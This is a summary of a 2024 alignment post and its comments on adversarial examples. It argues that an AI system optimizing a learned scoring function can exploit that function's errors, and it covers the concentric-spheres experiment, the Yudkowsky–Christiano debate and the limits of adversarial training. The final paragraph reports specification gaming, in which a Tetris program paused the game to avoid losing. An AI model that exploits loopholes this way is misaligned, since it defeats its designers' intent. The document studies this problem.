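*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 post on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), argues that adversarial examples matter even if nobody attacks the system. Suppose an AI system uses a learned function to score possible actions and searches for the one with the highest score. The search covers many options unlike anything in the training data, so it can find the function's errors much as an adversarial attack does. Scoring nearly all ordinary actions correctly would not be enough to make such a system safe.

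The post illustrates the gap with an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues. The two classes were points on two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, a network made no errors on 10 million random test points. Yet its boundary between the classes was an ellipsoid, and along most of its axes it lay inside the smaller sphere or outside the larger one. The network therefore misclassified some points on the spheres, and a deliberate search could find them. These data contain no hidden pattern for the network to use, so the example fits the fault view better than the other two.

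The post also recalls a 2018 exchange between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever a network learns, and thought no feasible amount of computing power would remove them. Christiano replied that classifying every perturbed image correctly probably takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them, but that adversarial training would probably work with enough of both.

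The post cautiously supports Christiano's view. Its main evidence is Gaziv and colleagues' finding that people respond to perturbations computed for adversarially trained networks. This support is limited because the perturbations were large enough to see and the experiment provides little evidence about an unbounded search.

One commenter argued that adversarial training treats symptoms. It needs a list of the changes an attacker may make and the right answer for each changed input. Neither is available when the "attacker" is a system searching through every possible action, and the people who supply the answers may have blind spots. Accuracy in fog fell after adversarial training, a small example of what can happen when a change is missing from the list.

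The same commenter saw the emphasis on high frequencies as a sign that networks generalize differently from people. Another cited ViT-22B, a 22-billion-weight transformer, as evidence that this goes away in larger models, but the first commenter suspected that its designers had been trying to score well on the shape-bias benchmark.

Another objection was that many real categories have no smooth boundary to learn. For example, whether a business plan will be profitable may depend on tiny details. The reply was that some function from plans to profits still exists, and that failing to approximate it on unusual plans is a limitation of the tools.

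One commenter, discussing intention, argues that a solution that looks brilliant and unconventional from the system's side may look like cheating to its programmers. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a program that learned to pause Tetris to avoid losing. The commenter adds that there is commercial pressure to build systems that find unexpected solutions, and that designers can't list every limit they want a system to stay within, because they take some of them for granted without realizing it.
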